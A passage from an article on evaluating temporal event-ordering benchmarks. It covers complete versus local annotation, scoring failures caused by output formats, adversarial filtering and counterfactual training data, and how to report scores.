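If local benchmarks inflate scores, the same systems should do worse on benchmarks that include distant pairs. NT-6 and TimeBank-Dense allow a fairly direct comparison because they use the same articles and the same six labels. No system in the table did clearly worse on NT-6, and the prompted models did much better.

For the trained systems, the size of the difference is uncertain. In their preprint, Eirew and colleagues reported that the Bayesian system scored 55.2 on TimeBank-Dense and 64.9 on NT-6, an apparent gain of almost ten points from complete annotation. The 55.2 came from a copy they had trained themselves. The published paper replaces it with the 65.0 that the system's developers had reported, and the gain disappears. The NT-6 score still comes from the researchers' own training, so neither comparison is quite fair.

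The prompted models' gain survives in the published version. With the full method, both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 15 points higher on NT-6. Asked about one pair at a time, they gained only about 7. The number of events may explain much of the difference. To fit each article into a single request, the researchers kept 18 random events per article in NT-6, while an average TimeBank-Dense article has about 42. They also found that their approach did worse on documents with more events, a problem that asking about single pairs should mostly avoid. The remaining 7 points could come from clearer labels. By their count, 33 percent of the event pairs in NarrativeTime are vague, compared with 45 percent in TimeBank-Dense. (Rogers and colleagues give about 15 percent for NarrativeTime, a figure that covers links to dates as well.)

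The preprint also reports scores by distance. On OmniTemp, GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower on pairs more than one sentence apart than on closer ones when it labeled all pairs at once, but equally well on both when it labeled one pair at a time. On NT-6, the pair-by-pair method instead did worse on distant pairs, by 8 points. Writing a timeline first reduced both gaps. These results suggest that distance can matter, although the figures from TIMELINE and LongT5's trouble with close pairs in NarrativeTime might suggest that it never does. But the same model had trouble with distant pairs under a different method on each dataset, so the effect seems to depend on how the researchers prompt the model as much as on the text.

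Eirew and colleagues consider labels for whole documents especially important for models that cannot learn a benchmark's label patterns in training. When they tested transitive inference, it restored few distant links, so nobody can easily complete a local benchmark afterwards. This supports annotating every pair from the start. The evidence for complete annotation is therefore stronger than the evidence that incomplete benchmarks inflate scores.

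### Lost rows in a large table

The most demanding test of this kind comes from Sakhawat and colleagues. Its 360 narrative passages contain 7,627 events and 101,880 event pairs, each labeled with one of Allen's thirteen relations. Most passages are personal stories that place events relative to one another ("two weeks after"), and only 22 mention a year or a day of the month.

A model had to return all its answers for a passage as one table, with a row and a column for each event. The table covered every pair in both directions so that the researchers could check whether the two answers were consistent. The longest list had 78 events, which required more than 6,000 entries. If a row had the wrong number of entries, the scoring program could not match them to events, so it rejected the row and counted every pair in it as wrong.

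Scored this way, no model matched the 60.7 percent accuracy of always answering "before". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the five, reached 45.2 percent, although its macro-F1 was far above that baseline's.

Rejected rows caused most of DeepSeek's accuracy deficit. Its coverage, the share of pairs with a usable answer, was 60 percent. About 18 percent of the rows it wrote had the wrong length, and more than three quarters of those were off by a single entry. On passages with 8 to 15 events, the three models with the highest coverage answered at least 96.8 percent of the pairs. On passages with more than 40 events, coverage was 34 percent for DeepSeek and 10 percent for GPT-6-Luna. DeepSeek also hit its output limit on 30 percent of those passages.

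The researchers then wrote a second program that saves part of a faulty row. Suppose the row for the Halmouth strike should have four entries (contains, contains, after, before), but the model writes "contains" three times. The program lines up the five entries with the four events once from the left and once from the right:

| Reading | Collapse | Explosion | Wage cut | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
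| From the left | contains | contains | contains | after |
| From the right | contains | contains | after | before |
| Accepted | contains | contains | – | – |

Where the two readings agree, the position of the extra entry doesn't matter, so the program accepts the answer. For the wage cut, the program can still check the row where the model gave the same pair in the other direction. If that row puts the wage cut before the strike, then the strike came after the wage cut.

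The next table shows the effect for the four models that gave enough usable answers. The last two columns cover only the pairs that each model answered under the strict rule.

| Model | Coverage, strict | Coverage, recovered | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, recovered | Accuracy on answered pairs | "Before" on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60% | 84% | 45% | 63% | 75% | 59% |
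| GPT-6-Luna | 48% | 87% | 35% | 58% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 58% | 98% | 33% | 54% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 35% | 64% | 20% | 36% | 59% | 62% |

DeepSeek's score rose 18 points, matching the baseline, though the model gave no new answers. The recovered answers were as accurate as the others, so the strict rule had understated the model's ability.

Accuracy on answered pairs somewhat overstates the models' performance, because those pairs come mostly from short passages. A fairer method keeps a model's answers under the strict rule and fills every gap with "before". DeepSeek then reaches 70 percent, nearly ten points above the baseline. Gemini and Qwen reach 58 and 59 percent, slightly below it, so format alone does not explain their low accuracy.

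The format also explains little of the low macro-F1. DeepSeek's score rose only from 0.270 to 0.301 when the recovered rows were included, and it was 0.349 on the answered pairs alone. The model still recognized almost no overlaps.

### The same problem in other tests

Scores that mix ability with formatting are common outside event ordering. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test, a simple program failed to find the model's answer in 1 percent of responses from the largest Gemma 3 model and 47 percent of those from a small Llama 3 model.

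Failures to read a model's answers can even reverse a comparison. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studies how models perform when they read or write compressed language. On science and mathematics questions, one small model seemed to improve with compression, but the share of its responses with a readable answer had risen from 49 to 88 percent. The paper therefore doesn't report such gains where the scoring program could read fewer than 95 percent of the uncompressed responses.

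A different format might have prevented most of the lost rows. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests models on producing data in JSON, a common format that puts a name beside every value. Of 21 models, 19 produced invalid JSON in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Wrong values were the main problem, at 17 to 31 percent even for models that followed the required structure well. Eirew and colleagues used a similar format, with the names of both events next to each label, and ran the model again whenever pairs were missing. Sakhawat and colleagues never reran a request based on the model's output, and their tables required the model to count columns, which has little to do with understanding a story.

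*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) had small models turn sentences into structured commands, and just shortening the names used in those commands lowered one model's score by 10.6 points. A score for a whole document therefore depends on the prompt and scoring program as well as the model.

### Flashbacks and order of mention

The narratives also show how models use the order in which events appear. A model sees the events in the story and again in the accompanying numbered list, and the two orders usually match. In the Halmouth item, both would place the strike before the wage cut, although the wage cut happened first.

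Among pairs with a clear before or after, DeepSeek was right on 91 to 92 percent of those it answered when the story, the list or both had the earlier event first. When both had the later event first, as in a typical flashback, it was right on 74 percent. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite was right on only 38 or 23 percent, depending on the story's order, when the list had the later event first, so it may have relied on the list or preferred to answer "before". Benchmark makers could remove one of these cues at no cost by shuffling the list.

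Pairs in the same or adjacent sentences were again harder than distant ones. DeepSeek got 61 percent of the close pairs and 51 percent of the others wrong, counting missing answers as errors. Close pairs more often have one of the rare relations, which accounts for part of the difference.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

Checking a complete set of answers for contradictions doesn't require the correct labels. DeepSeek's answers for the two directions of a pair almost never conflicted, and 88 percent of its complete sets of labels described a possible timeline. Yet a quarter of its answers were wrong. A model that puts one event at the wrong time can still order the other events consistently with that mistake.

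Sakhawat and colleagues also used an optimization program to turn each model's answers into a consistent timeline. Accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points, but nearly all of the gain came from filling in missing answers, and labeling those pairs "before" worked better. On the pairs the models had answered, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. Consistency constraints helped more in the experiments of Eirew and colleagues, where they added between 0.5 and 5 points to a majority vote. Their program drew on five runs and could discard the labels with the least support. With one answer per pair, or two at most, a program has little basis for choosing which conflicting labels to change.

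The models' errors usually came from misreading the events, and rarely from failing to combine facts. In the annotators' labels, 89 percent of the pairs in a typical passage follow from two other pairs, so a model that got both of those right could have worked out the third. Models had both right for at most 4.4 percent of the distant pairs they got wrong, compared with 66 to 78 percent of the pairs they got right.

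The dataset is unusual because the researchers wrote the stories and labeled them themselves. Without agreement figures, nobody knows what a careful human reader would score. In 32 passages the labels contradict each other, because the annotators treated "meets" as transitive. If one event ends as a second begins, and the second ends as a third begins, the first comes before the third and doesn't meet it. The researchers tested each model with one prompt and ran it once. The experiment cost less than nine dollars in model use and included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it provides little evidence of what models can do now.

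### Stronger models and shorter answers

In *From Single- to Cross-Document*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a related task. Each of 150 items has at least three events from two or more Chinese news reports, with explicit dates removed. The model orders the events twice, once by start time and once by end time. The table gives the percentage of correct orderings.

| Model | By start | By end |
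|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 84 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 44 | 20 |

Most models did much worse on events' end points, which MATRES and OmniTemp leave out, than on their starting points. A benchmark that tests only starting points therefore overstates how well these models can determine when events happened. GPT-5.2 Pro's two scores differed by less than one point, so this source of inflation may shrink as models improve.

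The benchmark can also inflate scores, because language models produced the original labels and several of those models, including Claude Opus 4.5, were later tested on it, though people reviewed every item. A separate set of questions about single pairs understates how a model would do on ordinary pairs, because Wen and colleagues removed pairs with explicit time words and favored pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 71 percent on such pairs within one document, although it put whole lists of events in order more often than that.

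Asking for an ordered list also avoids the trouble with large tables. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, includes a task that asks a model to sort nine shuffled parts of an article by when the events happened. The scoring program checks the order of each pair. The nine lines of output determine the order of all 36 pairs, and these orderings cannot contradict one another. However, a simple list cannot show that one event contains another or that the text leaves an order open.

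### How much a complete test measures

When every event pair is scored, misreading a single event can cause many errors. In a document with *n* events, each event belongs to *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/*n*. One misplaced event can therefore make up to 12 percent of the pairs wrong in a story with 17 events. In the narratives where DeepSeek made at least five errors, the event with the most errors was involved in 31 percent of the narrative's errors on average.

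For the same reason, a complete benchmark provides less evidence than its number of pairs suggests. OmniTemp's test set has 1,082 pairs, but they come from only 151 events in ten summaries, so the half-point difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the Bayesian system is too small to show which is better. Sakhawat and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole passages and got a range of 57.3 to 64.1 percent for the accuracy of always answering "before". About 800 unrelated pairs would give an equally wide range, although the narratives contain more than 100,000 pairs.

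## Repairing a benchmark and what the repair costs

Benchmark makers have tried to fix these problems by labeling more pairs, removing items that are too easy, and adding training data that contradicts a shortcut. Each repair has changed scores, and most have introduced a new bias.

### Complete annotation with EventFull

The main obstacle to complete annotation is time. Eirew and colleagues built EventFull, the tool behind OmniTemp, so that people without expert training could label every pair in a set of events. The annotator works in three stages:

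1. **Order.** The tool highlights one pair at a time in the text, beside a graph of the answers so far. The annotator chooses before, after, equal or uncertain. The tool then fills in every label that follows from the answers and warns the annotator about contradictions.
2. **Identity.** For each event, the annotator picks out other mentions of the same event. Only mentions labeled "equal" can qualify.
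3. **Cause.** For each event, the annotator picks its causes from the events that came before it.

Each stage narrows the choices in the next. For an average document in the pilot study, annotators made about 59 judgments of order, 5 of identity and 79 of cause. The order stage took 44 minutes, the identity stage 8 and the cause stage 17. Agreement was slightly higher than in MAVEN-ERE for both order (a kappa of 0.72 against 0.68) and cause (0.78 against 0.70).

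The tool saves less work when a text presents events out of order. It starts with the first event in the text and tries to build a chain of "before" labels, because stories are usually told chronologically. On the Halmouth item, which mentions the wage cut late, an annotator would still have to judge nine of the ten pairs. If the same events were presented in chronological order, six judgments would be enough.

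The larger drawback is the limit on events. Eirew and colleagues found that the task became difficult for non-experts beyond 18 events, so annotators kept only the most important ones. That left an average of 136 pairs per document in the pilot, about 23 percent of the 595 that all the eligible events would form. At the pilot's pace, labeling all 595 would take more than three hours per document.

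Choosing events at random instead of by importance would avoid favoring easy pairs. But annotators would have to order more minor events and might agree less often.

### Filtering out easy items

Adversarial filtering removes items that a model finds too predictable, so nobody has to identify the shortcut first. A common method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it in detail:

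1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called its features.
3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the features of one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right. An item that classifiers got right 19 times out of 20 scores 0.95.
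5. Remove a batch of the items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are above a set threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a textual inference dataset, using RoBERTa features. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column is a control in which models were trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered one.

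| | Original data | Random subset | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Filtering reduced the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but the control suggests that the smaller training set accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people on the original data and 15 points below them on the filtered data.

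The filter must have removed many items that RoBERTa had solved by using the premise, as well as shortcuts. If it had removed only shortcuts, the full model's lead over the hypothesis-only model should have grown, but it shrank from 21 points to 14. The method carries this risk because its features come from a model already trained on the task, so a simple classifier may succeed either because of a shortcut or because the model has learned something real.

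### Pairs that GPT-4o got wrong

Wen and colleagues used a simpler selection method for the questions about single event pairs in MiGUE-Bench, their Chinese news benchmark. They left out pairs joined by an explicit cue such as "afterward" or "because", and favored pairs that GPT-4o got wrong. Each question about order or cause has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The table gives percent accuracy for some of the models, which date from 2025.

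| Model | Order, same document | Order, different documents | Cause, same document | Cause, different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 78 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 70 | 71 | 60 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 80 | 63 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 66 | 68 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 49 | 46 | 34 |

The five large models scored within 5 points of one another on questions about the order of events in the same document. With 300 questions, a gap of that size could be due to chance. When the same models sorted whole lists of events by when they started, their scores ranged from 44 to 87 percent. The two tasks differ in several ways, but selecting hard pairs may have hidden some of the differences between models.

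Wen and colleagues published no scores for unselected pairs, so the effect of the selection on these results is unknown. An invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose 60 percent of the pairs in an article have an overt cue, and a model correctly orders 95 percent of those and 70 percent of the others. Its accuracy on the whole article is 85 percent, but its accuracy on a test that excludes the pairs with cues would be 70 percent, even though using such cues is part of ordering events.

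The selection may also have favored Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max proposed the labels for pairs in the same document, and a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. Pairs that GPT-4o got wrong were probably often among those disagreements, so Claude may have been tested on many labels it had chosen. Human review of the questions limits this problem but may not remove it.

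### The dispute over adversarial selection

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a test doesn't become useful just because current models fail it. Selecting the examples that one model gets wrong can remove whole skills from the test that this model has mastered but another might lack. It also rewards models for differing from the one used to filter the examples, even if they are no better.

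Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and 100 of their errors are on the same pairs. If the benchmark is filtered to keep only the 200 pairs that A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores 50 percent. Filtering by B's errors instead would reverse the scores, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these concerns with 18 models and four datasets. They trained the models on ordinary data and used AFLite to filter only the test items. When the strongest model did the filtering, no model scored above 45 percent on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80 and 90. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model fell, often by several places, when the filter used its own base model.

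On the two datasets with separate answers from several annotators, stronger filters also left more items on which people had disagreed. The same could happen with event pairs. *ConTempo* rejected about 7 percent of the definite labels in the MATRES test. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, 70 of them mislabeled, and a model finds the true order of 90 percent of the pairs in each group. It will be marked wrong on 93 correctly labeled pairs and 63 mislabeled ones. If a benchmark kept only those 156 pairs, about 40 percent of its labels would be wrong.

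Researchers who filter reply that people can still answer most of the remaining items, since they scored 78 percent on the filtered version of SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues also found that filtering can produce better training data. They tested RoBERTa on HANS, a separate dataset designed to defeat common shortcuts. On one type of item, it scored 28 percent after training on all of SNLI, 20 percent after training on a random third, and 46 percent after training on a filtered third.

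This is good evidence that many of the removed items had taught the model shortcuts, but it concerns training data, and the objection is about tests. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove items that are simply easy. A filtered test helps researchers find what models still get wrong, but they also need a score on unfiltered pairs to tell how often a model will be right about an ordinary article.

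Bowman and Dahl prefer ordinary tests that are larger and more carefully labeled. They estimate that researchers need a few thousand items to reliably detect an improvement from 80 to 81 percent. The MATRES test has 837 pairs. They also estimate that a test with 500,000 items, each annotated ten times, would cost more than $1 million.

### Training data that contradicts a shortcut

Researchers can also leave the test alone and try to stop models from learning the shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to change training items just enough to make a different label correct. The edited items resemble contrast sets, but models train on them. For SNLI, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

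| Training items | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

Training on the edited items, with the amount of data unchanged, raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points but lowered it by about 4 on the original test. Part of that loss may come from giving up a shortcut that still works on that test. A simpler model that saw only the hypotheses fell from 60.2 to 44.0 percent on the original test, so the edits had made the shortcut much less useful.

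The large gain was measured on test items that workers had edited in the same way as the training items, so data from other sources is a better check. Kaushik and colleagues ran that check for their second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Training on edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on tweets and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews. They report no such check for textual inference. The work on both tasks cost $10,778.

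In event ordering, the gains have been smaller. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* added stories with an unusual order of events to RoBERTa's training data, which raised its scores on MATRES by less than 2 points. The paper compares this method with several others, including Learned-Mixin and AFLite, which is used here to filter the training data. Learned-Mixin trains the main model together with one that sees only the event words, so the main model gains less by repeating what those words suggest. The table gives micro-F1 on MATRES. Conflicts are event pairs for which a common pattern leads to the wrong answer.

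| Method | All pairs | Conflicts (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70.8 | 58.0 |
| Added stories | 72.2 | 59.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | 71.0 | 59.2 |
| AFLite | 64.3 | 55.1 |

AFLite raised the score from 54.8 to 62.5 where verb tenses were misleading, but lowered scores on the other three kinds of conflict. It removes training items, and MATRES has far fewer of them than SNLI. On TORQUE, the added stories raised F1 by only 0.4 points on all questions and 0.6 on conflicts. Each model was trained and tested on the same benchmark, so these results don't show whether the gains carry over to other datasets.

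Wang and colleagues apply a correction for event words to a model's answers. The correction added 2.4 points on MATRES but only 0.1 when they tested the same model on the manual subset of TDDiscourse.

Adding data can also overcorrect. Strikes usually come before the contracts that settle them, and a model trained equally often on both orders would lose a useful default for when a text doesn't state the order.

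### What to report with a score

The cheapest repair is to publish more information about each score. For an event-ordering benchmark, readers need:

- accuracy at each distance between events, with the number of pairs
- F1 for each label, and any labels that the researchers merged or dropped
- the majority and text-order baselines on the same pairs
- coverage, and accuracy on the answered pairs alone
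- whether vague pairs stay in the test, and whether a model gets credit for recognizing them

Without this information, published scores can be impossible to compare. Wang and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 83.1 on the manual subset of TDDiscourse, while Fan and Strube's much larger model scored 57.9. But Wang and colleagues' system cannot output "includes" or "is included", which are the correct labels for 57 percent of that subset. Even if it made no other mistakes, it could score only about 60 on the original labels. Wang and colleagues must have merged or dropped some labels, so the two scores come from different tasks.

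Detailed results also let readers estimate how a model would do on whole documents. In the weighted average of local and distant accuracy, a local benchmark supplies only one of the two values. Readers can get around this by dividing the pairs by something other than distance, such as whether the text gives a date for both events. Suppose a local benchmark and a 15-sentence document have these mixes:

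| Kind of pair | Share of benchmark | Share of document | Accuracy on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events dated | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Other pairs | 80% | 50% | 70% |

The model's score on the benchmark is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74 percent. Using the document's mix instead gives an estimate of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80 percent. Counting the document's shares doesn't require knowing the order of any events. The calculation works for accuracy but not for F1.

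The estimate assumes that a model is as accurate on distant pairs as on local pairs of the same kind. Suppose that is true of dated pairs, but the model gets only 50 percent of the other distant pairs right. If 16 percent of the document's pairs are local, with the same mix of kinds as the benchmark, the model's real accuracy is about 73 percent. The benchmark then overstates accuracy slightly, whereas by the first estimate it understated accuracy by 6 points.

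A small random sample of distant pairs can test the assumption. At the pace of the EventFull pilot, about 45 seconds per judgment, one annotator could label 100 pairs in 75 minutes. The standard error would be about 5 points, small enough to reveal a drop from 70 to 50 percent.
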